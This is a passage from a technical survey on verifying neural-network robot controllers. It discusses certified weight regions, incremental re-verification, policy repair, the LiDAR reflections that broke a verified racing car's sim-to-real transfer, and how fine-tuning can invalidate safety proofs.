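The true average error is unknown, so the computer estimates it from N samples and adds a margin. For an error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) at confidence 1 − β. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires a measured worst case of at most 6.1%. The margin is valid only if the samples were not used to choose the box. The paper specifies held-out data, but its outline of the algorithm uses the same dataset for training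 and for the search.

### Results on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on classification and language tasks, not on robots. In one test, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, with a certified minimum accuracy on the digits it had learned before. In the hardest version, where the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far, its average accuracy was competitive with standard methods for reducing forgetting, which give no guarantee. Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, including 13 for the search, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

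For larger networks, the team certified and fine-tuned only the last part. They trained a single layer on top of frozen language models to detect hate speech, then fine-tuned it on five other datasets. They did the same for classifying sentiment in text in several languages. The restricted updates sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new task, but the certificates often guaranteed a substantial part of the accuracy on the old one.

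The size of a box was a poor guide to its usefulness. When the search aimed only for size, the digit network averaged 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. Much of the box's growth was in weights that barely affect the output. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised the average to 39%. The best average, 73%, came from using a little data from the second pair to choose which weights to leave free and freezing the other 82.5%, although the 15 runs varied widely. A robotics team might get similar data by running the unchanged policy on the robot for a few episodes, as in the warm start that As and colleagues recommend.

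These certificates limit average error, which can be low despite rare but dangerous failures, just as average reward can be high. An engineer could instead set φ to 1 if a run from a given starting state breaks the safety property and to 0 otherwise, so that δ limits the violation rate. But computing the certificate would then require bounding whole runs of the policy and plant together, for every set of weights in the box.

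### Re-checking with the old proof

A team that doesn't want to confine its updates to a region can verify the new weights after every update. Many verification programs use *branch and bound*, which splits a hard problem into easier pieces, and they can reuse much of this work in the next proof.

Suppose the corridor model has a = 1.2 and k = 0.45, so the next deviation is 1.2x − 0.45x, with x between −1 and 1. A program that uses simple interval arithmetic bounds the size of each term separately, at 1.2 and 0.45, and adds these to get a limit of 1.65 on the size of the next deviation. The true limit is 0.75, because both terms contain the same x and partly cancel.

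It therefore splits the corridor in half and checks each half. For x between 0 and 1 the limit is 1.2, which is still too high, so it splits this half as well. For x between 0.5 and 1 the limit is 1.2 − 0.225 = 0.975, and for x between 0 and 0.5 it is 0.6. Both are below 1, and the same limits apply to the left side of the corridor because it is a mirror image. The proof takes seven checks: one for the whole corridor, two for the halves and four for the quarters.

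Now fine-tuning raises k to 0.5. The program can skip the first three checks and go straight to the four quarters, which all pass. For some updates, it could skip those checks too if the original proof had used an interval for the weight. The quarters pass for every k between 0.42 and 0.48, so an update from 0.45 to 0.47 would need no new proof.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses both shortcuts. Its program keeps the old branches and builds an *interval neural network*, in which each weight is a range around its current value. The proof holds while every weight stays within its range. If any weight leaves its range, the program builds a new interval network. Unlike the box of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the interval network covers every input in the verified pieces rather than an average. If an update changes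 only the last layer, the program can also reuse the limits already computed for the earlier layers.

The main test used a network that predicts a person's next movements, which a robot working beside people might need. It had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and Wei and Liu updated it 100 times. Reusing the branches reduced the average check time from 11.55 seconds to 3.90, and adding the interval network reduced it to 0.43. When only the last layer changed, all three shortcuts together took 0.12 seconds. However, the program confirmed the required limits on the predictions for only about 93% of the input set, so a robot that relied on this check would have no proof for the remaining 7%. Checking from scratch gave nearly the same figure, so the shortcuts did not cause the gap.

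Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, present a complete verifier, which, given enough time, either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. It stores all the splits from the first proof as a tree, removes those that helped little, and starts the next proof from the ends of the remaining branches. In the best case, this reduced proof time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for small networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

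Ugare and colleagues made most of these updates by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which engineers do to make networks faster, or by changing every weight at random, rather than by fine-tuning. With random changes of 10%, restarting from the old tree was slower than starting afresh on four of five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. Small updates are therefore easier to re-check, and they also help to keep fine-tuning stable.

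| Study | Network | Change to the weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Liu | Motion prediction, 100 neurons per hidden layer | Learning step, all layers | 27 times |
| Wei and Liu | The same | Learning step, last layer only | 94 times |
| Ugare and colleagues | Collision avoidance, 300 neurons | Rounding to 16 or 8 bits | 9.5 or 3.1 times |
| Ugare and colleagues | Five image classifiers, 512 to 9,508 neurons | Rounding to 16 or 8 bits | 1.25 to 4.43 times |
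| Ugare and colleagues | The same | Random, 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| Ugare and colleagues | The same | Random, 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

For changes to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues also prove how far the weights can move before the old tree might need new splits. The size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, must be at most

m / (c · h),

where m is the smallest margin in the old proof, h is the largest possible size of the signals entering the layer, and c is the size of the coefficients in the property. With m = 0.5, c = 1 and h = 10, the limit is 0.05. If the layer has 100 weights, they can all change by 0.005. A proof with a wide margin thus comes with a small certified region of its own.

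Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, adapt a different type of verifier, which searches for a violation by solving equations and inequalities. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the update. When reuse was slower, they found that a small change to the weights had substantially altered the network's behaviour.

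### Repairing a policy without losing what works

If a new policy fails its check, the team can restore the last verified weights or try to repair the new ones. But a repair is another update and can break something that worked. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for a closed-loop property.

The method divides the possible starting states into small regions. A verifier called Verisig tries to prove that every run from a region succeeds, and runs from 100 random starts in each region help reveal failures. The repair algorithm takes the failing regions one at a time and makes small random changes to the policy's weights, mostly keeping those that improve the runs from that region. It rejects any change that causes a failure in sampled runs from regions that have a proof or have already been repaired.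 Since samples can't prove that a region is still safe, Verisig checks all the regions again at the end.

In one test, a policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons had to keep a simulated underwater vehicle between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Out of 2,000 regions, the repair reduced the number with known failures from 896 to 166 and increased the number verified from 141 to 173. All of the original 141 stayed verified. The same kind of search without protection for verified regions fixed just as many failing regions, but nine verified regions lost their proof.

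In the other test, a simulated car had to reach the top of a hill. Verified regions rose from 366 to 469 out of 900, and again none lost its proof, whereas the unprotected search lost 29. But the protection didn't cover the 11 regions where sampling had found no failure and Verisig had found no proof. The algorithm repaired 123 failing regions, but the number failing fell by only 113, from 523 to 410, so ten of those 11 must have started to fail.

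Starting regions with no known failures and no proof can be very common. After the repair, they made up 83% of the underwater vehicle's starting regions, while only 9% had a proof. A rule that protects only what the team has proved would let later updates break most of what works.

### Evidence about the plant and evidence about the policy

These proofs all concern a network or a model, so applying them to a physical robot also requires a bound on the reality gap. Fine-tuning doesn't change the robot's mass or the floor's friction, so a team can separate the evidence about the plant, which remains valid after an update, from the evidence about the policy, which may no longer hold.

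The plant evidence is a bound γ(x, u) on the difference between the model and the robot, of the kind Sangeerth and colleagues compute. It has to hold for every state x and command u, because fine-tuning can make the policy send commands it never sent before. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels skid whenever a command exceeds 0.5, so that the command has no effect. With k = 0.45, the policy never sends such a command between the walls, and thousands of measured runs would show no skidding. Fine-tuning then raises k to 0.6, which is safe in the model with a = 1.2. At a deviation of 0.9, the new policy sends a command of 0.54, the wheels skid, and the robot moves to 1.08, through the wall. A bound that comes only from the old policy's runs therefore depends partly on that policy, and the team can't carry it over to a new one.

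With a bound that covers all states and commands, the team can combine the methods in this section:

1. Measure γ(x, u) and record the conditions under which it holds, such as the range of floors, loads and battery levels.
2. Prove that the initial policy is safe on the model under every error that γ allows.
3. Compute a region of weights around the policy for which the same proof works.
4. Fine-tune on the robot. Before each episode, check that the new weights lie in the region. If they don't, project them back into it or verify them separately, starting from the old proof. If both fail, run the last verified weights.
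5. Compare the model's predictions with the robot's movements during every episode. If an error exceeds γ, or the conditions change, stop learning, measure the gap again and repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the corridor, suppose the model has a = 1.2 and the measured bound is γ = 0.05|x| + 0.1|u|, which allows for a slightly slippery floor and for steering that is up to 10% too weak or too strong. For positive k, the robot is safe if

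|1.2 − k| + 0.05 + 0.1k ≤ 1,

which holds for k from about 0.28 to 1.95. The team can update k as often as it likes within this interval without measuring anything again. If the floor gets wet and the first part of the bound rises to 0.15|x|, the interval shrinks to about 0.39 to 1.86. A policy with k = 0.3 then loses its certificate, even though nobody changed its weights.

This division is sensible because measuring the plant takes time on the robot but is needed only when the plant changes, while the frequent checks after updates need only a computer. But the division doesn't make it easier to measure the gap for every state and command of a physical robot.

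### Network size, closed loops and room to learn

The verification experiments used networks with at most about 9,500 neurons. Many walking policies are smaller than this, but vision-language-action models are far larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and that the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

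One remedy is to let fine-tuning change only a small part of the policy. In the humanoid experiment by Hu and colleagues, the weights stayed fixed on the hardware and only the latent input z changed. A verifier could treat z as another network input and check the policy over a box of z values, without using intervals on the weights. Low-rank updates also leave fewer numbers to adjust, but each number affects a whole row or column of weights, so even narrow ranges could produce loose bounds.

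Closed-loop properties are a bigger obstacle to re-checking than network size. Wei and Liu re-checked a network property in 0.43 seconds. The underwater vehicle's policy was smaller than their network, but Lu and colleagues needed an average of 233 seconds to prove its closed-loop property for each of the 2,000 starting regions. That is about 130 hours of computing, or just over three hours on their 40 processors. The hill-climbing car's policy was smaller still, but its proof took almost four times as long in total because its runs lasted 110 seconds instead of 30. If the parking car of As and colleagues needed a three-hour proof before each of its 20 training episodes, the proofs would add two and a half days to 80 seconds of driving.

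Sometimes a closed-loop property can be proved by checking a single step. The branch-and-bound proof for the corridor showed that from anywhere between the walls, the next position is also between the walls, which proves the property for runs of any length. For other robots, engineers need a safe set like the one a guard uses, and a plant model with a gap bound. They can then work out which commands keep the robot in the set from each state, and the verifier only has to show that the policy always chooses one of them. That is a network property, so the fast methods for re-checking might apply. But safe sets are hard to find for robots with many joints or frequent ground contact, and the policy has to choose correctly everywhere in the set, including in states it would rarely visit.

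A certified region may also be too small for the robot to learn what it needs. In the corridor, a reward that penalises steering would push k down to the lower limit of 0.4 and hold it there. On the slipperiest permitted floor, where a is 1.4, the robot would then never hit the wall, but it would also never return to the middle.

The team can then compute a new region around the current weights, which are still certified, and continue training from there. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this with stored data from earlier tasks, and with enough data it greatly improved learning in the harder digit tests. The approach suits a robotics team well, because its plant model can produce fresh runs whenever the search needs them. In the two-weight example, recentring the box would eventually let the policy reach the weights 2 and 0.5. The policy could never reach −1 and −1, which also give the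 original policy, because every path there passes through a product of zero, where the robot doesn't steer at all. Those weights would pass direct verification at once, since that check doesn't depend on how the policy reached them.

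## Does a proof about the simulated robot hold on the physical one?

If nobody retrains a policy after verifying it, the proof can fail on the physical robot only if the physical plant differs from the simulated one. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved that several neural-network policies keep a simulated racing car away from the walls, then ran the same networks on the physical car. Two of the verified policies crashed in most of their runs when the LiDAR faced ordinary, partly reflective walls.

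### The car and its model

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car. In the study, it drives at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 metres per second, through hallways 1.5 metres wide with right-angled turns. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances of up to 5 metres to the nearest obstacle along each of many laser rays. Ten times a second, the policy uses the LiDAR readings to set a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

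The plant model has two parts. The *dynamics model* tracks the car's position, speed and heading, and treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels never slip sideways. The *observation model* computes what the LiDAR will read from a given position and heading. If a wall is at distance d, and a ray points at an angle φ away from the shortest line to that wall, the reading is

d / cos φ.

This simple formula makes proofs hard. In the middle of the hallway d is 0.75 metres, so a ray at 80 degrees reads 4.32 metres and a ray at 81 degrees reads 4.79. If the heading is uncertain by one degree, a proof has to allow for 47 centimetres of uncertainty in that reading. Near a corner the same ray might also hit any of several walls.

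The team trained twelve policies in simulation, six with each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both train an actor and a critic, but TD3 uses two critics to make learning more stable. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and took 21 rays as input. The reward penalised crashes and, outside the turns, large steering angles. The steering penalty was partly meant to produce smooth policies that are easier to verify.

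The closed-loop property is that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. In that time it reaches top speed, turns and gets roughly halfway down the next hallway.

### How Verisig proves the property

Verisig, the tool that Lu and colleagues later used to check their repaired policies, relies on *reachability analysis*. It computes sets of states that contain every possible run, rather than simulating runs one at a time:

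1. It takes a narrow slice of the starting range, at first 0.5 centimetres wide.
2. It works out the range of readings that each ray could return from anywhere in the slice. If a ray could hit either of two walls, it follows each possibility as a separate path.
3. It works out the range of steering commands the network could give for those readings. To do this, it converts the network into equations of the same kind as the car's, so that one solver handles both.
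4. It computes a set containing every state the car could be in a tenth of a second later.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for all 70 time steps and checks that no set comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

The computed sets are always somewhat too large, and the excess builds up from step to step. A set can grow until it touches the forbidden zone even though the simulated car would never go there, so a failed proof doesn't mean that the policy is unsafe in the model. The team then tried again with slices of 0.2 and 0.1 centimetres.

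Seven of the twelve policies passed. Each proof took 42 to 115 hours of total computing time, though the slices could run in parallel on an 80-core machine. About a tenth of this time went to the neural network, and most of the rest went to the plant, especially the LiDAR. Verisig finished 98 of the 100 slices for a policy that read 41 rays, but it finished no proof for policies with 61 rays. A full scan from this LiDAR has 1,081 rays, so the method can handle about 4% of them.

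### Ten runs each in two hallways

Ivanov and colleagues ran the hardware tests in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the simulated one. It contained reflective surfaces, which can interfere with a LiDAR. Each 21-ray policy drove the car ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall within 7 seconds.

| Policies | Result of verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
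|---|---|---|---|
| Five TD3 | Proved with 0.5 cm slices | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| One TD3 | Verification software crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Two DDPG | Proved with 0.2 cm slices | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Four DDPG | No proof after 10 hours on 0.1 cm slices | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The seven proved policies were safe in 64 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 47 of 70 with them uncovered. The other five policies were safe in 45 of 50 and 29 of 50. The proofs ruled out crashes in the model, so the proved policies' 6 crashes with the surfaces covered and 23 with them uncovered are all failures of transfer. The proved property may have failed more often than that, because a car that passed 10 centimetres from a wall counted as safe on hardware even though it had broken the 0.3-metre limit.

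Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered hallway. Their results support only the narrower claim that proved policies usually drove safely where the model was accurate. Having a proof made no visible difference in that hallway, where 91% of runs were safe for policies with a proof and 90% for policies without one. The study also did not test policies that the verifier had shown to be *unsafe* in the model. Including them for comparison would have been a better test of whether the verifier's verdicts predict safe performance.

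In the uncovered hallway, 67% of runs were safe for policies with a proof and 58% for those without, because a larger share of the proved policies were trained with TD3. Among the TD3 policies, 90% of runs were safe with or without a proof. Among the DDPG policies, those with a proof did worse, with 2 safe runs out of 20 against 20 out of 40 for those without. One of the two proved DDPG policies had 2 safe runs out of ten and the other had none.

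The training algorithm predicted how safe a policy would be much better than the proofs did. TD3 policies were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs, and DDPG policies in 22 of 60. Every TD3 policy had more safe runs than every DDPG policy, which would happen about one time in 924 if the algorithm made no difference.

The authors instead interpret the results by how hard each policy was to verify. A network that needs thin slices reacts strongly to small changes in its input. In simulation, such policies took very different paths from nearly identical starting points, and they were also the ones that crashed on hardware. The table partly supports this reading, because all five policies that passed with the widest slices were robust. But the four DDPG policies that couldn't be verified even with the thinnest slices did better than the two that could. Every DDPG policy was also harder to verify than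 the five proved TD3 ones, so the study can't separate the effect of input sensitivity from the effect of the algorithm. Slice width is still a useful warning sign, and anyone who runs the proof already has it.

### A sound proof with a false premise

When a laser ray hits a shiny surface at certain angles, it bounces away from the sensor, and the LiDAR registers open space where there is a wall. The observation model doesn't include these faults. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in both hallways to them, including the few crashes in the covered hallway, where some faults remained.

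Verisig's proof correctly showed that the car stays clear of the walls if it moves and senses as the model describes. In the real hallway, the car's sensing didn't match the model, so the proof no longer guaranteed that the car would avoid the walls.

To check this explanation, the team went back to the simulator and removed five rays at random around the turn. Of the four policies they report, two DDPG policies were safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two TD3 policies in 75% and 83%. On hardware, with the surfaces uncovered, the same four had been safe in 0%, 40%, 90% and 90% of runs. The simulator could thus reproduce the failure fairly well once the team knew to remove rays.

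One bad reading can send the corridor robot through a wall in a single step. Suppose a is 1.2 and k is 0.45, which is safe, and the robot works out its deviation x from its measured distance to the right-hand wall. At x = 0.5, that distance is 0.5. If the ray is reflected and the sensor returns its maximum of 2, the robot computes x = −1, which would put it against the left-hand wall. It steers right by 0.45 and moves to 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.05, past the right-hand wall at x = 1.

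In this example the floor and the weights are exactly as in the proof. A team that measured the one-step gap as Akella and colleagues did would find no error, because the robot responds to every command as predicted. But the robot chooses the wrong command. A bound on the dynamics therefore has to come with a separate bound on the sensors.

A real LiDAR can differ from its model in its noise as well as its reflections. *End-to-end Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2023) tested an unverified learned policy on the same type of car. The car mostly got round the track safely, but its steering was less stable than in simulation because the real sensor noise followed a different distribution.

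Control theorists call a model *reachset conformant* if, at every time step, the outputs it allows include every output of the real system. The LiDAR model failed to meet this condition. A reading of 5 metres where the model allows only 1 metre breaks it. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) explains that when a model is conformant, safety properties proved by reachability analysis transfer to the real system.

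An engineer can try to restore conformance by adding uncertainty to the model. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) added the uncertainty needed for models of robots that touch objects to enclose every recorded measurement. Their models include the sudden changes that occur at contact, and they demonstrated the method on two robots with three degrees of freedom. But a model that encloses all past measurements may not enclose the next one. By the usual rule, a team would need 299 further runs that all stay within the model to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of runs leave it.

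For the racing car, a conformant model would have to include missing rays. If up to five of the 21 rays can fail at once, there are 27,896 possible patterns of failure at each time step, and a proof would have to cover them all. No such proof can exist for the four policies above, because removing five rays made them crash in simulation. A model with missing rays would therefore have revealed the problem before anyone drove the car, but it wouldn't have solved it. The team tried to train a policy that could cope with missing rays, and none of their training algorithms produced one.

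### Adding the reflections to the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, returned to the car and used 115 of the recorded runs to try to learn where the reflections occur. For each position and heading, a neural network predicts which rays will fail, and the model sets those rays to the maximum distance. The network makes a yes-or-no decision for each ray because reflections are abrupt. If it predicted distances directly, its output would change smoothly between 1 metre and 5, giving the model intermediate readings that never occur.

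They then added a second network, a *denoiser*, which estimates what the LiDAR should have read when rays are missing and passes the restored scan to the original policy. With both networks, Verisig proved that one TD3 policy takes the turn without a crash from anywhere in a 20-centimetre starting range. This proof took 8,236 slices averaging about three hours each, or 2.8 years of computing in total. The original proof for the same policy took 90 hours.

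The new proof assumes that rays fail where the network predicts, which is more realistic but still partly false. The version of the network that Verisig could handle got every ray right in 87% of scans. Those were the scans it was trained on, since the team had too little data to set some aside for testing, and it may do worse on new ones. In simulation with this noise model, most policies crashed about as often as they had on the real car, but one DDPG policy was safe in 88% of simulated runs and only 40% of real ones.

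Waite and colleagues left a hardware test of the denoiser to future work. Even a good result would be hard to interpret with the policy they chose, because it had already driven safely in nine of its ten uncovered runs without a denoiser. They also describe all twelve of the original policies as verified, whereas the 2019 results list seven. If all twelve were verified, the transfer record is no better, because verified policies then crashed in 44 of 120 uncovered runs.

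In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) measure how wrong the car's estimate of its position and heading can be, instead of trying to predict individual rays as before. They pass only the resulting error bound to Verisig. The bound comes from *conformal prediction*, which is based on ranking runs by their largest error. If 19 recorded runs and one new run all come from the same conditions, the new run has a one in 20 chance of containing the largest error, so there is a 95% probability that its errors stay within the largest error in the 19 recorded runs.

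A single bound for the whole track would be too loose because most of the error occurs near the corner, so the method computes a separate bound for each region. With a simple steering rule in place of the learned policy, Verisig showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for 5 seconds, at 95% confidence. In 2,000 further runs, the bounds held 97.5% of the time. However, all of these runs were computer-generated. With real data, the method would need recordings from the hallway where the car will drive, because covering the surfaces changes the conditions.

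Other researchers have used the car as a test case in simulation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) removes three or five rays from the simulated LiDAR to test software that monitors the car's safety while it drives.

### Flaws carry over more easily than proofs

When a verifier finds a violation, it returns the exact input that causes it, and an engineer can try that input on the robot. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used this to choose among policies for a TurtleBot that has to reach a target without a map. They trained 780 small networks, all of which reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts, so success rate gave little reason to prefer one to another.

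A verifier checked each of 780 robot navigation networks for six flaws. Three were collision flaws, in which the robot drives forward even though it senses an obstacle ahead and free space to the side. In the other three, the robot turns endlessly on the spot. The verifier found at least one flaw in 778 networks, and 752 could drive into an obstacle. A faster, gradient-based search found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision flaws that the verifier found. The rejected networks also misbehaved in tests on a physical TurtleBot.

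The collision checks transfer well because they concern only the network and need no model of how the robot moves. The checks for endless turning cover up to 12 steps and need only a very small model of the robot's motion. The robot turns 30 degrees at a time and its seven laser rays are 30 degrees apart, so each turn shifts six of the readings by one place.

Confirming a flaw also takes much less evidence than confirming a low failure rate, because it requires a single physical collision rather than many runs. The hardware runs of Akella and colleagues all succeeded, and Curcio and colleagues describe their policies as transferring reliably, but neither group did enough physical runs to confirm the failure rates bounded in simulation.

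### Checking one simulated pass at a time

Of the racing-car runs that a proof had cleared, 9% ended in a crash with the surfaces covered and 33% with them uncovered. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) call this rate the *false clearance risk*, the probability that a property fails in deployment given that it passed in simulation. They built an auditing system to measure it.

The system audits AI agents that control smart-home devices, not trained robot controllers. Most trials switch a light on or off, so failures do no harm and the team can repeat the trials hundreds of times. For each trial, the system fixes a scenario, a property and when to check it, then runs the scenario in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home with a camera. It applies the same rule to both and records a pass, a fail or an abstention.

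The simulator passed all 240 light trials in the main set, which followed a fixed plan. The number of wrong passes depended on the property.

| Property | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
|---|---|
| The software reports the command as completed | 240 of 240 |
| The software reports the light's state correctly | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the light in the right state | 42 of 240 |
| The light is in the right state once it has settled | 0 of 240 |

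All 42 failures on camera came from checks made within a quarter of a second of the command to switch the light off, when the lamp was still lit. The lamp went out soon afterwards, so "the light is off" held in every trial once the lamp had settled, but often failed in the first quarter of a second. If the 240 trials were independent, the zero in the last row would rule out failure rates above 1.2% at 95% confidence. They came from a few sessions in one home, so the evidence is weaker than that.

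#### Why the audit sometimes abstains

A check can fail because the light is wrong or because the camera is. A test before each session therefore checks whether the camera can distinguish between the light being on and off. Its brightness readings for the two states must differ by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the typical scatter in the readings. If the camera fails this test, or the evidence from the test is missing, the system abstains.

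The rule mattered in practice because daylight kept changing. Two early sessions failed the test, one at dusk and one around midday. If the audit had counted missing evidence as agreement, the simulator would have looked perfect when the camera detected nothing. Zhan and colleagues also report how often the system abstained, because leaving out the difficult trials without reporting it would also make an audit look accurate.

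The racing-car study had no such independent measurement of the car's position. The recordings contain only scans from the LiDAR, the sensor that caused the crashes, so Waite and colleagues had to use those scans and the original LiDAR model to estimate where the car was and how close it came to the walls.

#### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether past failures predict new ones. They calculated failure rates for each property and type of action, fixed them in advance, and used them to predict failures in a situation they had not measured physically, in which opening a door switches on a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, rather than from SimuHome. In all eleven sessions, which totaled 132 trials, the predictions were better than those of a baseline that ignored the property.

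The eleven-out-of-eleven result is weaker than it sounds. Six of the last eight sessions produced identical outcomes, so they are hardly separate tests. In seven of those eight, a simple lookup table of each device's past delays made better forecasts. The lookup table did well under controlled lighting, but in the first three sessions, which had natural light, the two methods performed too similarly to rank.

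A second simulator added nothing, because it agreed with the first wherever both could produce a verdict and missed the same failures. Studies of simulation-gap functions may also have missed failures, since they used a second simulator in place of a physical robot. At two other sites, 200 trials produced no false clearances in the reported or settled state, because the relays there confirm a command before the software updates its report. An audit's result therefore applies only to the installation where it was done, even when another installation uses the same simulator and task.

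### Which properties carried over, and what to test next

The closed-loop property mostly held on the physical car when the LiDAR behaved as modelled. The crashes were attributed to the sensor, so the dynamics model, a bicycle model that ignores sideways slip, was apparently good enough at 2.4 metres per second. This matters for domain randomisation, where engineers usually vary slip and friction. The model may not be good enough at higher speeds, because it is reasonable only up to about 5 metres per second and the car can reach nearly 18.

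Network properties also transferred to the physical robot, but like the guard in the FEARL experiment, they protect it only if the sensor readings are right. Claims about where things end up transferred best, and those about precise timing worst.

A better experiment on the same car would be fairly cheap. All the policies should come from one training algorithm, so that differences between algorithms can't explain the result. They should fall into three groups: policies with a proof, policies for which the verifier found an actual crash in the model, and policies for which it could establish neither. Cameras above the track, tested before each session as in SimVerity, would measure the car's distance from the walls, so that every run could be scored against the 0.3-metre limit in the proof.

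The team should also record, at every time step, whether the LiDAR scan and the car's movement stayed within what the model allows. If a proved policy breaks the limit while both are within the model, the proof depends on an unstated premise or the verification software has a bug. If it breaks the limit only when the scan or the movement falls outside the model, the guarantee is as reliable as its premises, and the team can measure how often those hold. With 7-second runs, the 299 runs needed for a 1% bound take 35 minutes of driving.

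Comparing proved and undecided policies takes more runs than the 70 and 50 that Ivanov and colleagues had. If proved policies crash in 5% of runs and undecided ones in 10%, the team needs about 430 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the new runs should take place in a hallway that nobody used to build the model, with its own glass doors and metal fittings, because a deployed robot will meet surfaces that its designers have never measured.

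## Does a verified property survive fine-tuning?

In the racing-car study, the physical car ran the same weights that the proofs covered. When a policy is fine-tuned after verification, the robot runs a network that nobody has verified. The new policy may still have the property, but the old proof is usually no evidence that it does.

### What the old proof says about the new weights

A proof for weights w and model M uses the numbers in w at every step, so it does not apply to different weights w′. Verifiers that reuse earlier work, such as those of Ugare and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, still have to prove the property again for the updated network, and the old proof at best makes that faster. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions for soundly carrying results from one check to the next, but only when both checks concern the same fixed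 network.

A proof can still hold after fine-tuning if it covers a region of weights that includes the new ones, or if it gives a margin and the change in the robot's commands stays within it. For example, the corridor robot's deviation x becomes (a − k)x, which is 0.75x when a = 1.2 and k = 0.45. From the wall, at x = 1, the robot moves to 0.75, which leaves a margin of 0.25. If fine-tuning changes the command by no more than 0.25 anywhere in the corridor, the robot still stays between the walls.

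With k = 0.2, the factor is exactly 1, so the property holds with zero margin. Lowering k to 0.199 raises the factor to 1.001, and a robot that starts at 0.5 then hits the wall on step 694. A verifier that outputs only "proved" gives the same result for k = 0.45 and k = 0.2.

### How a small change in the weights grows

To bound how far an update can move the robot, we first bound how much it can change a single command. Take a network with n layers whose activation functions, such as ReLU, never enlarge differences between inputs. For layer i, let D_i be the most that the change in its weights can stretch an input, H_i the size of the largest signal that enters the layer before the update, and g_i the most that the updated layer can stretch its input.

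Now replace the old layers with the new ones, starting from the last. Replacing layer i changes that layer's output by at most D_i · H_i, and the later layers, which are already new, can stretch this difference by g_(i+1) × … × g_n. Adding up the replacements gives a limit on the change in the command:

ε = sum over all layers of D_i · H_i · g_(i+1) × … × g_n.

If inputs have size at most 1, each layer at most doubles its input, and each D_i is 0.01, then ε is 0.12 for three layers and 51 for ten. The limit is therefore often too loose to be useful for deep networks.

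The second step is to follow the error through time. Let b be the most that a change of one unit in the command can move the next state, and c the most that one step of the old closed loop can stretch the distance between two states. If d is the distance between the old and new trajectories, then after one more step it is at most c · d + b · ε. Starting from the same state, after T steps it is at most

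b · ε · (1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1)).

With b · ε = 0.01, this never exceeds 0.1 if c is 0.9. After 100 steps, it reaches 1 if c is 1 and 26 if c is 1.05. The same update can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the robot corrects its errors or amplifies them.

These are upper limits, and most updates do less harm. But when fine-tuning lowered the corridor policy's k from 0.3 to 0.15, the robot had hit the wall by step 15, even though the first command from x = 0.5 changed by only 0.075. The old policy would have brought the robot to 0.10 from the middle by then.

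### Rewards that leave the property out

Fine-tuning moves the weights in whatever direction raises the reward. Suppose the corridor robot's training minimises

(next deviation)² + λ · (command)²,

looking one step ahead, where λ sets the cost of steering. The best weight is then k = 1.2/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 this gives k = 0.3, which passes the check. If the team later raises λ to 7 to save battery, the best weight becomes 0.15 and the robot eventually hits the wall. The property holds only while λ is at most 5, yet the walls don't appear in the formula at all.

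A reward that counted many future steps would favour a higher k, because it would include the penalty for the growing deviation. Adding the distance to the wall to the reward would address the problem more directly. A simulator can always supply that distance, but a physical robot may have no sensor that measures it well, so a team that moves training onto hardware may have to drop the term that kept the policy safe.

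### Data from a narrow set of situations

Even a good training signal protects behaviour only in the situations where the robot collects data. Suppose the corridor policy has a second weight, a constant offset m, so that u = −(kx + m). Initially, k = 0.3 and m = 0, with a = 1.2. The team then records demonstrations of firmer steering, but only at x = 0.5, where the demonstrated command is −0.45 instead of the policy's −0.15.

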